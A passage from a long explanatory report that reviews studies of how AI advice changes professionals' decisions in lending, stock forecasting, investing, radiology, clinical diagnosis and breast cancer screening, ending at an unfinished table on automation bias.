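None of this shows whether the right party won. People may decide not to appeal because they can't afford it, and a wrong judgment can be well written. Researchers could find out by having independent judges decide a sample of the same cases without knowing which group the original judge was in. Courts have the files for this, and the answer doesn't depend on what someone would have done if released, as it does in bail decisions.

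## What has AI advice done to decisions in lending and investment?

Lenders, unlike courts, can measure the result of a decision in money, although they can't see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Investors mostly avoid this problem, because the price of a share is public whether or not they bought it.

### Loan officers

A loan officer decides whether to lend, and often also the amount, the interest rate and the term. Officers aren't necessarily better than a good model overall, even though they may know things that are in no database, such as whether a customer has a large order coming. In a randomised experiment on car loans, *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found that an algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit than those of human underwriters and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk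 loans but worse on riskier and more complicated ones. A lender that automated the easy loans and passed the hard ones to people would therefore have given people the loans they handled worst.

Default rates are a risky way to compare decision-makers because they cover only the people who got loans. Suppose one officer approves 100 applicants and 5 default. A stricter officer approves 80 of the same people and 3 default, so the default rate falls from 5% to 3.75%. If a good loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $5,000, the first officer makes $70,000 and the second only $62,000. The stricter officer's employer would see the lower default rate but not that 18 of the rejected applicants would have repaid.

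Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran a randomised field experiment on what happens when lenders get more freedom to depart from a model. The 428 lenders were companies that let their business customers pay later and had to decide how much credit to give each one. They all used Credit2B, a platform whose neural network predicts late payment. The platform gives each customer a score from 0 to 100 and recommends a credit limit. At the end of November 2018, half of the lenders, chosen at random, got a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit on screen. None of the lenders knew they were in an experiment.

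The other half could also depart from the recommendation, though many needed a manager's approval. Across the whole sample, actual credit differed from the recommendation by 62% on average. So the experiment compares more discretion with less, and can't show how the model would have done alone.

Among lenders with the slider, the gap between actual and recommended credit grew by 18% more than in the control group. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, without lending more in total. Late payments then fell by 13% more than in the control group, and fewer of their loans went to collection agencies.

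The improvement came from private companies that had no social media accounts. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for listed companies, or for private ones on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter. This fits the idea that people add most when the model has the least information. Some lenders kept notes on their customers, and one note recorded a promise that began "Rest assured, we will eventually pay you guys". A supplier who knows the sender can judge how credible such a promise is.

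More discretion led to worse payment from customers that many lenders were competing for. But orders also rose by 68% more among lenders with the slider, so these lenders may have knowingly taken on risk to win sales. Credit2B's model predicts only late payment, and by that measure selling to a slow payer is a mistake even if the sale is profitable.

Costello and colleagues had only two months of results after the change. More generous credit might help a struggling customer pay on time for a month or two without making the customer a good risk. The platform didn't save the slider's movements, so the researchers inferred its use from the amounts lent. They also had no registered plan for which groups of customers to compare, so the result for private companies is less certain than the overall one.

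### Recent studies of overrides

A microlending platform in China provides some of the best evidence of complementarity in real lending. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, varied how much information loan officers had and whether the AI explained its recommendations. The smaller set of data had 12 items, such as income and payment history. The larger one added 60 more, including online shopping, phone use and visits to shopping centres. W. P. Carey News' *Better together* (2025) gives the default rates with the larger set:

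| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Loan officers alone | 10.6% |
| AI alone | 5.2% |
| Loan officers with AI and explanations | 3.1% |

The officers also reduced a gender bias in the AI, which treated online gaming as a sign of creditworthiness and so favored men.

These default rates could have the problem described above, since officers with AI might have approved fewer people. A related paper makes that less likely. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, also found that officers and an algorithm together outperformed either alone. In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said that the pair wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. But the two papers share two researchers and have very similar designs, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

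According to Lu, the researchers varied whether officers could see the main factors behind each AI recommendation, although the ASU article opens by reporting that officers did better when encouraged to evaluate the recommendations critically. Seeing the factors hardly changed how often officers disagreed with the algorithm, but it made their overrides more accurate. The most useful warning sign was an explanation that contradicted itself, for example when the algorithm recommended approval but most of the factors it highlighted counted against the applicant. Officers who disagreed too often made decisions worse, as one would expect when the algorithm is usually right.

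The gains were much smaller at the Zhejiang lender described earlier, where officers have the final say over a model's recommendations. Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. Compared with the model's recommendations, the officers lent more, charged less and allowed more time:

| | Model's recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average credit limit (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
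| Average interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Average term (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| Average profit per loan (yuan) | 12,109 (estimated) | 13,153 |

Profit was about 9% higher under the officers' decisions, but credit limits were about 27% higher, so some of the gain may have come from lending more. The gain averaged only 0.2% of the money lent. The officers reduced the profit on about 43% of loans, and the losses from their worst decisions were larger than the gains from their best.

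The profit for the model alone is also partly guesswork, because nobody made those loans on the model's terms. The researchers assumed that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on those terms. They also assumed that the company would have lent the money to someone else, at its average rate, if the model had rejected an applicant. Different assumptions could easily change a gain of 0.2%.

Chen and colleagues found that officers added more profit when their notes recorded information such as family support for the borrower. Officers added less when they came from the same town as the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and at the busiest hours of the day. They also did worse when they asked applicants for data that the model had already processed. The researchers take these requests as a sign of distrust in the model, and one officer told them that "we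 have better judgement than the model". But an officer might also ask because the case was difficult.

In July 2024 the company began to judge officers explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the number. After that, personal ties and approval targets did less harm, and the officers' extra information became more valuable. But paying people for better results doesn't by itself teach them when the model is right, and tiredness and distrust of the model did more harm than before.

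Chinese privacy law forbids the company from keeping data on rejected applicants. Chen and colleagues argue that the missing data doesn't affect their comparison, because the company told them that officers rarely reject anyone the model approves. If so, nearly all the missing applicants are people both the officers and the model would have rejected. The study therefore can't show how many good borrowers both would have turned down.

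Human reviewers can also make loans more expensive. LendingClub, an American online lender, randomly selects some borrowers for verification, which allows staff to review the algorithm's decisions. *Second Opinions*, a 2026 conference paper, compared borrowers with identical credit profiles and found that those whom staff reviewed got significantly higher interest rates. The increases predicted defaults that the AI had not, so the reviewers had found real information about risk. The paper suggests that they may also have been overcautious, because of their own incentives or because they were unsure about the AI. A borrower who would have repaid is worse off with the higher rate, even if the review helps the lender.

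People might be most valuable when the economy changes and a model's training data no longer apply. Khoei (2026), in *When Models Fail*, proposes this as a reason many car lenders still employ underwriters. An experiment with two months of results, like the one at Credit2B, can't test this idea.

### Stock analysts

A stock analyst studies companies and decides what forecast to publish. The analyst may be better than a model working from published accounts at understanding the value of a brand or a patent, or how a troubled company is likely to deal with its creditors.

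In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built an AI analyst that uses company disclosures, industry trends and economic indicators. On its own, it beat most human analysts. It did best when information was plentiful and easy to obtain. Human analysts did better on companies with many intangible assets or in financial distress. They caught up with the AI once "alternative data" about a company became available, provided their employers had built AI capabilities.

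The researchers then added the analysts' forecasts to the AI's data. IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023) reports that this combined model beat 57.8% of the analysts' forecasts, did better than the AI alone in most years, and made far fewer extreme errors. The analysts' forecasts therefore contained information that the AI lacked.

This combination was statistical. The analysts never saw the AI's forecast, and the model produced the final forecast. The researchers suggest that an analyst who combines AI's computing power with human understanding can perform best, but their experiment doesn't test that.

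Using a model to combine an analyst's forecast with an AI's can be easier to get right than giving the analyst the AI's forecast as advice. Suppose the analyst's forecasts are usually 10% too high. A model trained on past forecasts can learn to correct for this, while an analyst who receives the AI's forecast has to notice the habit and correct it. The analyst might also dismiss the AI's forecast because it looks too low.

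Chen and colleagues cite a study by Bertomeu and colleagues that used Italy's one-month ban on ChatGPT to show that analysts had made language models part of their work and that this affected their forecasts. A ban can show how analysts perform without a language model, but not whether the model would have done better on its own.

### Private investors

Private investors decide what to do with their own savings. They know when they will need the money, how secure their job is and how much loss they could bear, while the AI software has more information about how different investments move together.

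This makes automated advice most useful to people who own only a few stocks. If every stock has volatility σ, every pair has correlation ρ, and an investor puts equal amounts into n stocks, the volatility of the whole portfolio is

σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ)

If each stock has a volatility of 40% and each pair of stocks has a correlation of 0.3, going from 2 stocks to 10 cuts the portfolio's volatility from 32% to 24%. Going from 10 to 30 cuts it only to 23%.

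D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, studied a tool that builds portfolios from an investor's holdings and preferences. Users who had been poorly diversified bought more stocks, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns. Already well-diversified investors ended up with fewer stocks and gained less. In the 2018 working paper, the investors with the clearest gains had held fewer than five stocks.

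The tool also reduced some common mistakes but didn't eliminate them, according to the working paper. These included chasing recent trends and the disposition effect, the tendency to sell investments that have risen and keep those that have fallen. The investors had chosen to use the tool, and they had more money and traded more than those who hadn't, so people who would never have signed up might respond differently.

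A human adviser can also help by persuading clients to follow good advice. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with a large European savings bank to give customers investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI with a human banker who had the final say. Involving a banker didn't reduce the quality of the advice, and it made customers more likely to follow it, especially on riskier decisions. These customers also ended up better off financially. Their beliefs about the quality of the advice didn't explain the difference, so a banker's involvement might make bad advice more persuasive too.

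Many people have no banker to ask and may turn to a language model. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), research for a review by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, found that people are most comfortable with AI as an aid, but one in five UK adults are open to letting it make decisions for them. Demand seems strongest for help with debt, pensions and investments, where a mistake can be expensive and may take years to notice. In *Money Talks* (2025), the FCA describes two pilots it ran of language models for consumer guidance.

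There is still little evidence on whether such advice leaves people better or worse off. Another FCA experiment shows that asking people how confident they feel would not answer the question.

### Can explanations help people spot a wrong credit decision?

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine applying for credit and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision. Everyone saw the same five cases and earned money for correct answers. The algorithm had approved one applicant correctly and rejected one correctly. The other three were wrongly rejected:

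- **Wrong data:** the algorithm's data included a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have.
- **Too much weight on one factor:** it rejected someone who earned £180,000, looking only at debt collection accounts.
- **A missed factor:** it ignored another applicant's income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four explanations. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, with their sources and the average for past applicants. Another showed only the factors the algorithm had used and how important each was. A third combined these two, and a fourth also gave the exact rule behind the decision. The table shows the share of correct answers with the data list, and the change in percentage points with each of the other explanations.

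| | Data list | Factors used | Combined | Combined, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five cases | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct rejection | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Too much weight on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| A missed factor | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

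People who learned more about how the algorithm worked became more confident but less accurate. Belton and colleagues suggest that the fuller explanations led people to check whether the algorithm had followed its rule, when they should have asked whether the rule made sense. They describe this as a hypothesis, since the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

The overall score depends heavily on the choice of cases. Someone who accepted the approval and challenged every rejection, without reading anything else, would have got four out of five right (80%), better than the average with any of the three fuller explanations. The same approach would do badly if most rejections were correct, as may well be the case in real lending. The results for each type of error are more informative. If most of a lender's mistakes came from wrong data, the fuller explanations could even help slightly.

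Everyone in the experiment got some explanation, so the results can't show whether the data list was better than no explanation. The participants were members of the public judging decisions about an imaginary applicant, and a loan officer might use the same explanations differently.

In the Chinese lending experiment, explanations made officers' overrides more accurate. Officers could spot a mistake because the explanation contradicted itself. In two of the FCA's cases, the explanation accurately described a rule that was bad because it left something out. Explanations may help people find mistakes that show up as contradictions while making omissions harder to see.

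### Compared with courts and medicine

Finance has far fewer studies of people working with AI advice than medicine, where a single review covered 52. The field experiments in finance are also hard to combine because each changed something different, such as the lender's freedom to adjust a limit or the explanation an officer saw. In contrast, the two court trials of the Public Safety Assessment both randomised whether the judge saw the advice. Most of the lending studies also rely on a single company's private data, while the court trials used records from public courts.

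However, the loan officers in these studies were doing their real jobs with real money at stake, unlike doctors reading test scans or the crowdworkers in Ben Green and Yiling Chen's laboratory experiments on loans. The Chinese microlending experiment also found that officers working with the AI did better than either the officers or the AI alone, which neither court trial found. But in medicine, unlike in lending or the courts, a biopsy or a later scan can often show whether a decision was right, whichever option the doctor chose.

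## What has AI advice done to doctors' decisions?

Medicine has some of the most detailed evidence on how professionals use AI advice, because researchers can show the same scan to many doctors, with and without an AI's advice, and score every answer. Much of this evidence comes from old scans and written cases, but researchers have also run large breast screening trials with real patients.

### Radiologists and an X-ray classifier

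In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. For each possible abnormality, the radiologist estimated the probability that it was present and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. CheXpert, an AI image classifier from 2019, gave its own probabilities.

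The researchers showed radiologists the AI's probabilities in some cases but not others, and separately varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, such as the treating doctor's notes and lab results. The AI had only the X-ray. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

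By that standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, and the best statistical combination of its probabilities with the radiologists' would have reached 0.88, a modest gain.

The radiologists didn't get that gain, even though they had useful information that the AI lacked, which is one of the main ingredients of complementarity. That information was the clinical history, which reduced their average error by 4%. When they saw the AI's probabilities, they moved their own about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate, and they took 4% longer.

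Unfamiliarity with AI and carelessness are unlikely explanations. The radiologists had seen 50 example cases with the AI's output and had to pass a comprehension test. About 60% had used AI tools for radiology before. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference. They also did about as well as the hospital radiologists who had originally read the scans.

The average effect of roughly zero combines gains and losses. Advice helped radiologists when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when the AI's probability was intermediate. Extra information would never make an ideal user less accurate on average, because they could ignore it if it was useless, so the radiologists must have been misusing the advice.

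### Two mistakes with probabilities

Agarwal and colleagues describe what the radiologists did with a formula in terms of odds, meaning the probability of the abnormality divided by the probability of its absence:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's output is when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. For an ideal user, b and d both equal 1, and the evidence includes only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own reading.

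The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far less weight than their own. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Amin and colleagues built this double-counting into their theoretical model.

Giving the AI too little weight would not by itself have made anyone less accurate, because a radiologist who did only that would still move in the right direction, just not far enough. The harm comes from ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and the radiologist's. Suppose that 1 patient in 10 has a certain abnormality. A radiologist sees a cloudy patch on the X-ray and puts the probability at 20%. The AI has detected the same patch and reports 30%. Because 30% is well above the usual 10%, the radiologist treats it as new evidence, and with the estimated values of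 b and d, the radiologist's probability rises to about 30%. But if the AI detected nothing the radiologist had missed, that probability should have stayed at 20%.

The researchers sorted the radiologists' assessments by how someone who ignored the overlap would change their mind. They measured error as the distance between the stated probability and the experts' verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Expected change of mind | Share of assessments | Observed change in error with AI |
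|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, perhaps too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, these changes almost exactly cancel out, which is why the average effect was so close to zero.

The explanation fits the data better than the alternatives the researchers tried, but they hadn't registered this part of the analysis in advance. The finding that the advice didn't help on average doesn't depend on this part.

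### Sending the case to one or the other

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's predictions with their own judgment, a hospital might do better by relying on one or the other. Agarwal and colleagues compared three options for each case: the AI alone, the radiologist alone, and the radiologist with the AI's probabilities. They counted $10 for the radiologist's time and inferred from radiologists' follow-up decisions that a missed abnormality is about twice as bad as a false alarm. They then found the cheapest option for each level of the AI's probability.

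Whether the AI or a radiologist should decide a case depends on the cost of a missed abnormality. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs far more than that, radiologists should handle about half of the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's output. The best division of cases would produce more accurate diagnoses than radiologists make without AI, and would save about $4.90 of their time per case.

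If radiologists used the AI's advice ideally, the rule would instead have them handle a rapidly growing share of cases with the AI's help once a miss cost more than $100. So the case for keeping radiologists and the AI apart rests on mistakes that better training might correct, but the experiment didn't test whether it could.

There are other reasons to be careful with this rule. A radiologist who knows that the AI passes on only the doubtful scans may read them differently from the mix of scans in the experiment. The calculation also handles one abnormality at a time, while a real report covers everything on the X-ray. CheXpert is an old system that was not given the clinical notes. A current model given those notes would share more of the radiologist's information, leaving the radiologist less to add and more overlap to account for. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their conclusion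 holds for generative AI.

### Which radiologists gain?

Feiyang Yu and colleagues reanalysed data from the same research, covering 140 radiologists and 15 diagnostic tasks, and found that the AI's effect varied substantially between radiologists. One of the researchers said in Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* that "some are helped while others are hurt by it."

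Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools didn't reliably predict which radiologists the AI would help. Weaker radiologists didn't consistently gain more either, though a hospital that planned to give the AI to its junior staff first would probably expect them to.

In the data of Agarwal and colleagues, 48% of radiologists did better with the AI on the main abnormalities. That figure alone is weak evidence of real differences between people, because about half would also appear to improve if the AI did nothing and the scores moved at random. The reanalysis is stronger evidence, but it isn't an independent replication, and it concerns the same classifier, which is old. Agarwal and colleagues mention one possible predictor of who benefits, from 2026 work by Daniel Martin, who found larger gains among radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy.

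An AI that is usually right when the doctor disagrees with it can produce much larger gains. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed photographs of the ear, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 errors and turned 46 right answers into wrong ones, which raised their accuracy by 26 percentage points. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 cases. They were right in 96% of the 395 cases where they switched to the AI's answer, but in only 32% of those where they rejected it.

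The professors in the study rejected the AI's answer more often than the residents did, and were right in only 11 of their 26 rejections. A wrong rejection doesn't always lose a correct answer, because there are several possible diagnoses and the AI may have been wrong too. Still, these figures suggest many of the doctors would have done at least as well if they had accepted more of the advice. In 33 of the 46 cases where a doctor changed a right answer to a wrong one, the doctor's first diagnosis had matched the AI's, so bad advice can't have caused the change.

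### Doctors with chatbots

Unlike an image classifier, which answers a narrow question, a chatbot can discuss a whole case. In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues published the first randomised trial of a chatbot as an aid to diagnostic reasoning. Fifty doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine worked through written cases, half with GPT-4 and half with only their usual reference sources. The scoring credited their reasoning as well as the final diagnosis.

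*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 hardly helped the doctors, even though it scored 92% by itself.

This result describes GPT-4, which is long out of date. Written cases also suit a chatbot, because someone has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to write down. We can't tell from the scores why the doctors gained so little. Some may have rejected correct suggestions, and others may never have asked a question that would have produced one.

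A later trial used GPT-4 again but tested 92 doctors on managing a patient's care instead of on diagnosis. The cases came from real patients, and the doctors received the information in stages, as they would in a clinic. According to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Better Together* (2025), the doctors with the chatbot did better on several patient-care tasks than those without it, and spent more time on each case. So the disappointing result for diagnosis doesn't carry over to everything doctors do. Part of the gain may have come from the extra time, if the chatbot made them think for longer. Doing better than colleagues without a chatbot also shows only augmentation, since complementarity would require doing better than the chatbot alone as well.

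In a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested an interface in which the clinician and the AI first assess the case independently, and the AI then writes a synthesis of the two assessments. With an ordinary chatbot, a doctor can miss out on a correct diagnosis by not asking for one. This design removes that problem, but the clinician can still reject a correct diagnosis.

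In a trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still scored lower when the researchers planted errors in the AI's advice (described in Bihorac, 2026, *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?*). Every doctor in the trial took the course, so the trial can't show how much the course helped.

### A certified tool that saved time

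All these trials used general-purpose models or a system built for research. The ALLIANCE trial, by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues, tested Prof. Valmed, a language-model tool certified as medical software. Eighty-two doctors from seven hospitals in two countries diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases, first unaided and then with either Prof. Valmed or ordinary search tools. The results below come from Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026).

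| | First diagnosis right, before | First diagnosis right, after | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prof. Valmed | 22.2% | 33.3% | 94 seconds |
| Ordinary search | 23.3% | 35.0% | 206 seconds |

Doctors who used the AI became 11 points more accurate (top row), but doctors who looked things up in the usual way improved just as much. The top row alone would therefore overstate the AI's effect. The two groups also didn't differ significantly in their reasoning, their confidence or how often their top three answers included the right one.

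Yesil Science sees this as speeding up "confident mistakes". That seems harsh, since the doctors made no more mistakes per case than the others and took less than half the time. This would help a busy clinic, especially if doctors spent the time saved with patients. It is more worrying that about two thirds of the diagnoses in both groups were wrong. The researchers also reported overconfidence and over-reliance on the AI.

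Chatbot advice has improved doctors' decisions about care, but newer and more specialised software can still leave their diagnoses no better than a search engine does. Using an old chatbot or lacking medical software therefore does not fully explain the gap in the 2024 trial.

### When doctors stop looking

Doctors at work can ignore AI advice, whereas in an experiment they have little else to do but consider it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week study of SHAKED, a system built on several language models, in a busy emergency department. The study followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the system.

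Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs from SHAKED clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. But doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Patients stayed for an average of 4.9 hours in both the unit with SHAKED and the comparison unit. Consultations took 9.4 minutes less in the unit with SHAKED, but this difference could have been chance.

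Doctors also used the system less as each shift went on. Every additional hour at work reduced a doctor's odds of opening it by 28%. A doctor who opened it for half of all patients at the start of a shift would open it for 42% an hour later and 21% after four hours.

Yesil attributes the drop to tiredness. That is plausible, but the department may also get busier during a shift, or doctors may see more patients they don't need help with. Doctors were far more likely to use the system for radiology consultations, so at least some of the drop could come from doctors sensibly choosing when to use it. The two units may also have differed in other ways, and length of stay is a poor measure of whether the doctors' decisions were right.

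Researchers studying an online clinic at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, had a similar problem. *AI matches, sometimes beats physicians*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the study covered 461 virtual visits and that raters often preferred the AI's recommendations to the doctors' final decisions. The doctors could see the recommendations, but the researchers couldn't confirm that they had read them. A doctor whose decision differed from the AI's may have considered its recommendation and rejected it, or may never have scrolled down to it. Some of the researchers worked for K Health, which makes the AI.

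The K Health system also gives advice selectively, withholding recommendations when its confidence is low, according to *AI Recommendations Versus Physician Decisions* (2025), the research paper on these visits. The X-ray experiment gives some support for this approach, since the predictions that made radiologists perform worse were the uncertain ones.

Doctors who do read an AI's advice don't necessarily value it less because it comes from an AI. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's, and adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed the source was an AI or a human. An earlier experiment by Gaube, Suresh and Raue found something similar for doctors who weren't radiologists, but radiologists rated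 the same advice about X-rays lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI. In that experiment, wrong advice reduced accuracy whatever the label.

Equal adoption doesn't show good judgement, however, unless the two kinds of advice were also equally good.

### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

The best evidence of benefit in practice comes from breast cancer screening. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for regular mammograms, and two radiologists normally read each one. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support.

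The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined how many radiologists would read it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the image for the radiologists to look at.

| Per 1,000 women | Standard double reading | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
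|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 5.0 | 6.4 | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| Cancers found between screenings | 1.76 | 1.55 | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |

Radiologists with AI found about 29% more cancers, without a significant increase in false alarms. They also had 44% less reading to do. Nearly all of that reduction must have come from sorting examinations between one reader and two. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of examinations went to a single reader, which means an average of 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a reduction of 45%.

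The trial can't show whether the additional detections came from the marks or the risk score. The marks may have drawn radiologists' attention to cancers they would have missed, or the score may have led them to look more closely at the images that contained cancer.

### The cancers between screenings

Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal mammogram and the next screening. These tend to be more aggressive, and a better screening method should leave fewer of them.

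Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The researchers had decided in advance that AI support would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than without AI. The upper end of the margin of error was 18% higher, so AI support narrowly passed.

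This shows that the AI method was not much worse on this measure, but it doesn't show that it was better. A difference of 11 cancers among 106,000 women could easily be chance. Lund University, which ran the trial, reports "12 per cent fewer interval cancers" in its announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, without mentioning this possibility. The interval cancers in the AI group were also less often invasive, large or of an aggressive type, but the trial's paper presents these differences as descriptive.

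With AI, sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, which is unlikely to be chance. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation, because radiologists with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2. Taken at face value, these figures mean that most of the additional cancers wouldn't have been diagnosed before the next screening. Some would have been found at that screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, in which case those women had treatment they didn't need.

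Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive, and sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they started. That makes harmless cancers less likely to explain the whole increase, but it doesn't rule them out. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

### What other screening programmes add

MASAI compared one or two radiologists using AI with two radiologists working without it. No group had the AI decide alone, so the trial can't show complementarity. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and the AI alone found 2% fewer, though the margins of error overlap. A full test would also need the results of one radiologist alone.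 The AI in ScreenTrustCAD also acted as a separate reader, so the gain came from combining independent judgements and not from advice.

Of these studies, Korea's AI-STREAM comes closest to a simple test of advice, because one radiologist normally reads each mammogram there. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, and the number of women they called back did not change significantly. Programmes in Denmark and Germany have also reported finding about 1 more cancer per 1,000 women, but they didn't randomise women, so other differences may have contributed.

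Averaging the prospective studies is not very informative. The review pools MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM into a detection ratio of 1.13, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.55, but advises readers not to use the figure because the three studies addressed different questions. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* (2026) also stresses that the benefit depends on the tool and on how a clinic integrates it into its workflow.

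During colonoscopies, AI can mark possible growths on the video while the doctor is looking. Sánchez describes a trial with 685 patients in which the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, rose from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another trial with 1,058 patients, it rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Most of the gain in the first trial came from small adenomas, and neither trial measured whether fewer people got cancer. Using the AI may also erode doctors' skills, which the next section covers.

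Sánchez concludes that AI has helped doctors with detection tasks like these but not with open-ended diagnosis. This may be because doctors can check detection advice more easily. When the AI marks a spot on a video, the doctor can examine it at once, and a false alarm takes only a few seconds to dismiss. A radiologist who is told that a patient has a 30% chance of an airspace opacity has nothing new to look at, and has to work out how much of the information behind that estimate they had already taken into account.

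## Why does advice sometimes make judgement worse?

Advice can make people's judgement worse in several ways. They may follow advice that is wrong, or count the same information twice when accurate advice is based on information they have already used. A risk score may lead them to care more about risk than they otherwise would. After months of working with an AI, they may become worse at doing the task without it.

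### Following wrong advice

Radiologists grade mammograms by how suspicious they look, using a standard scale called BI-RADS. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

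| Radiologist's experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is very large, but it is the difference between results with right advice and results with wrong advice. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI. Some radiologists would have misgraded the 12 mammograms anyway, so the experiment can't show how many errors the wrong suggestions caused. Sánchez adds that the AI's error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use.

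The radiologists also rejected about a fifth of the fake AI's correct suggestions. If the rates in the table applied to all 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists would have graded about 62% correctly and the very experienced ones about 71%, compared with 70% for the fake AI.

Other studies did test people without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of the opposite mistake, where the AI missed some of the cancers. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts.

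*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest of these experiments. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. The clinicians saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one.

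| Error | Without AI | With wrong or biased advice |
|---|---|---|
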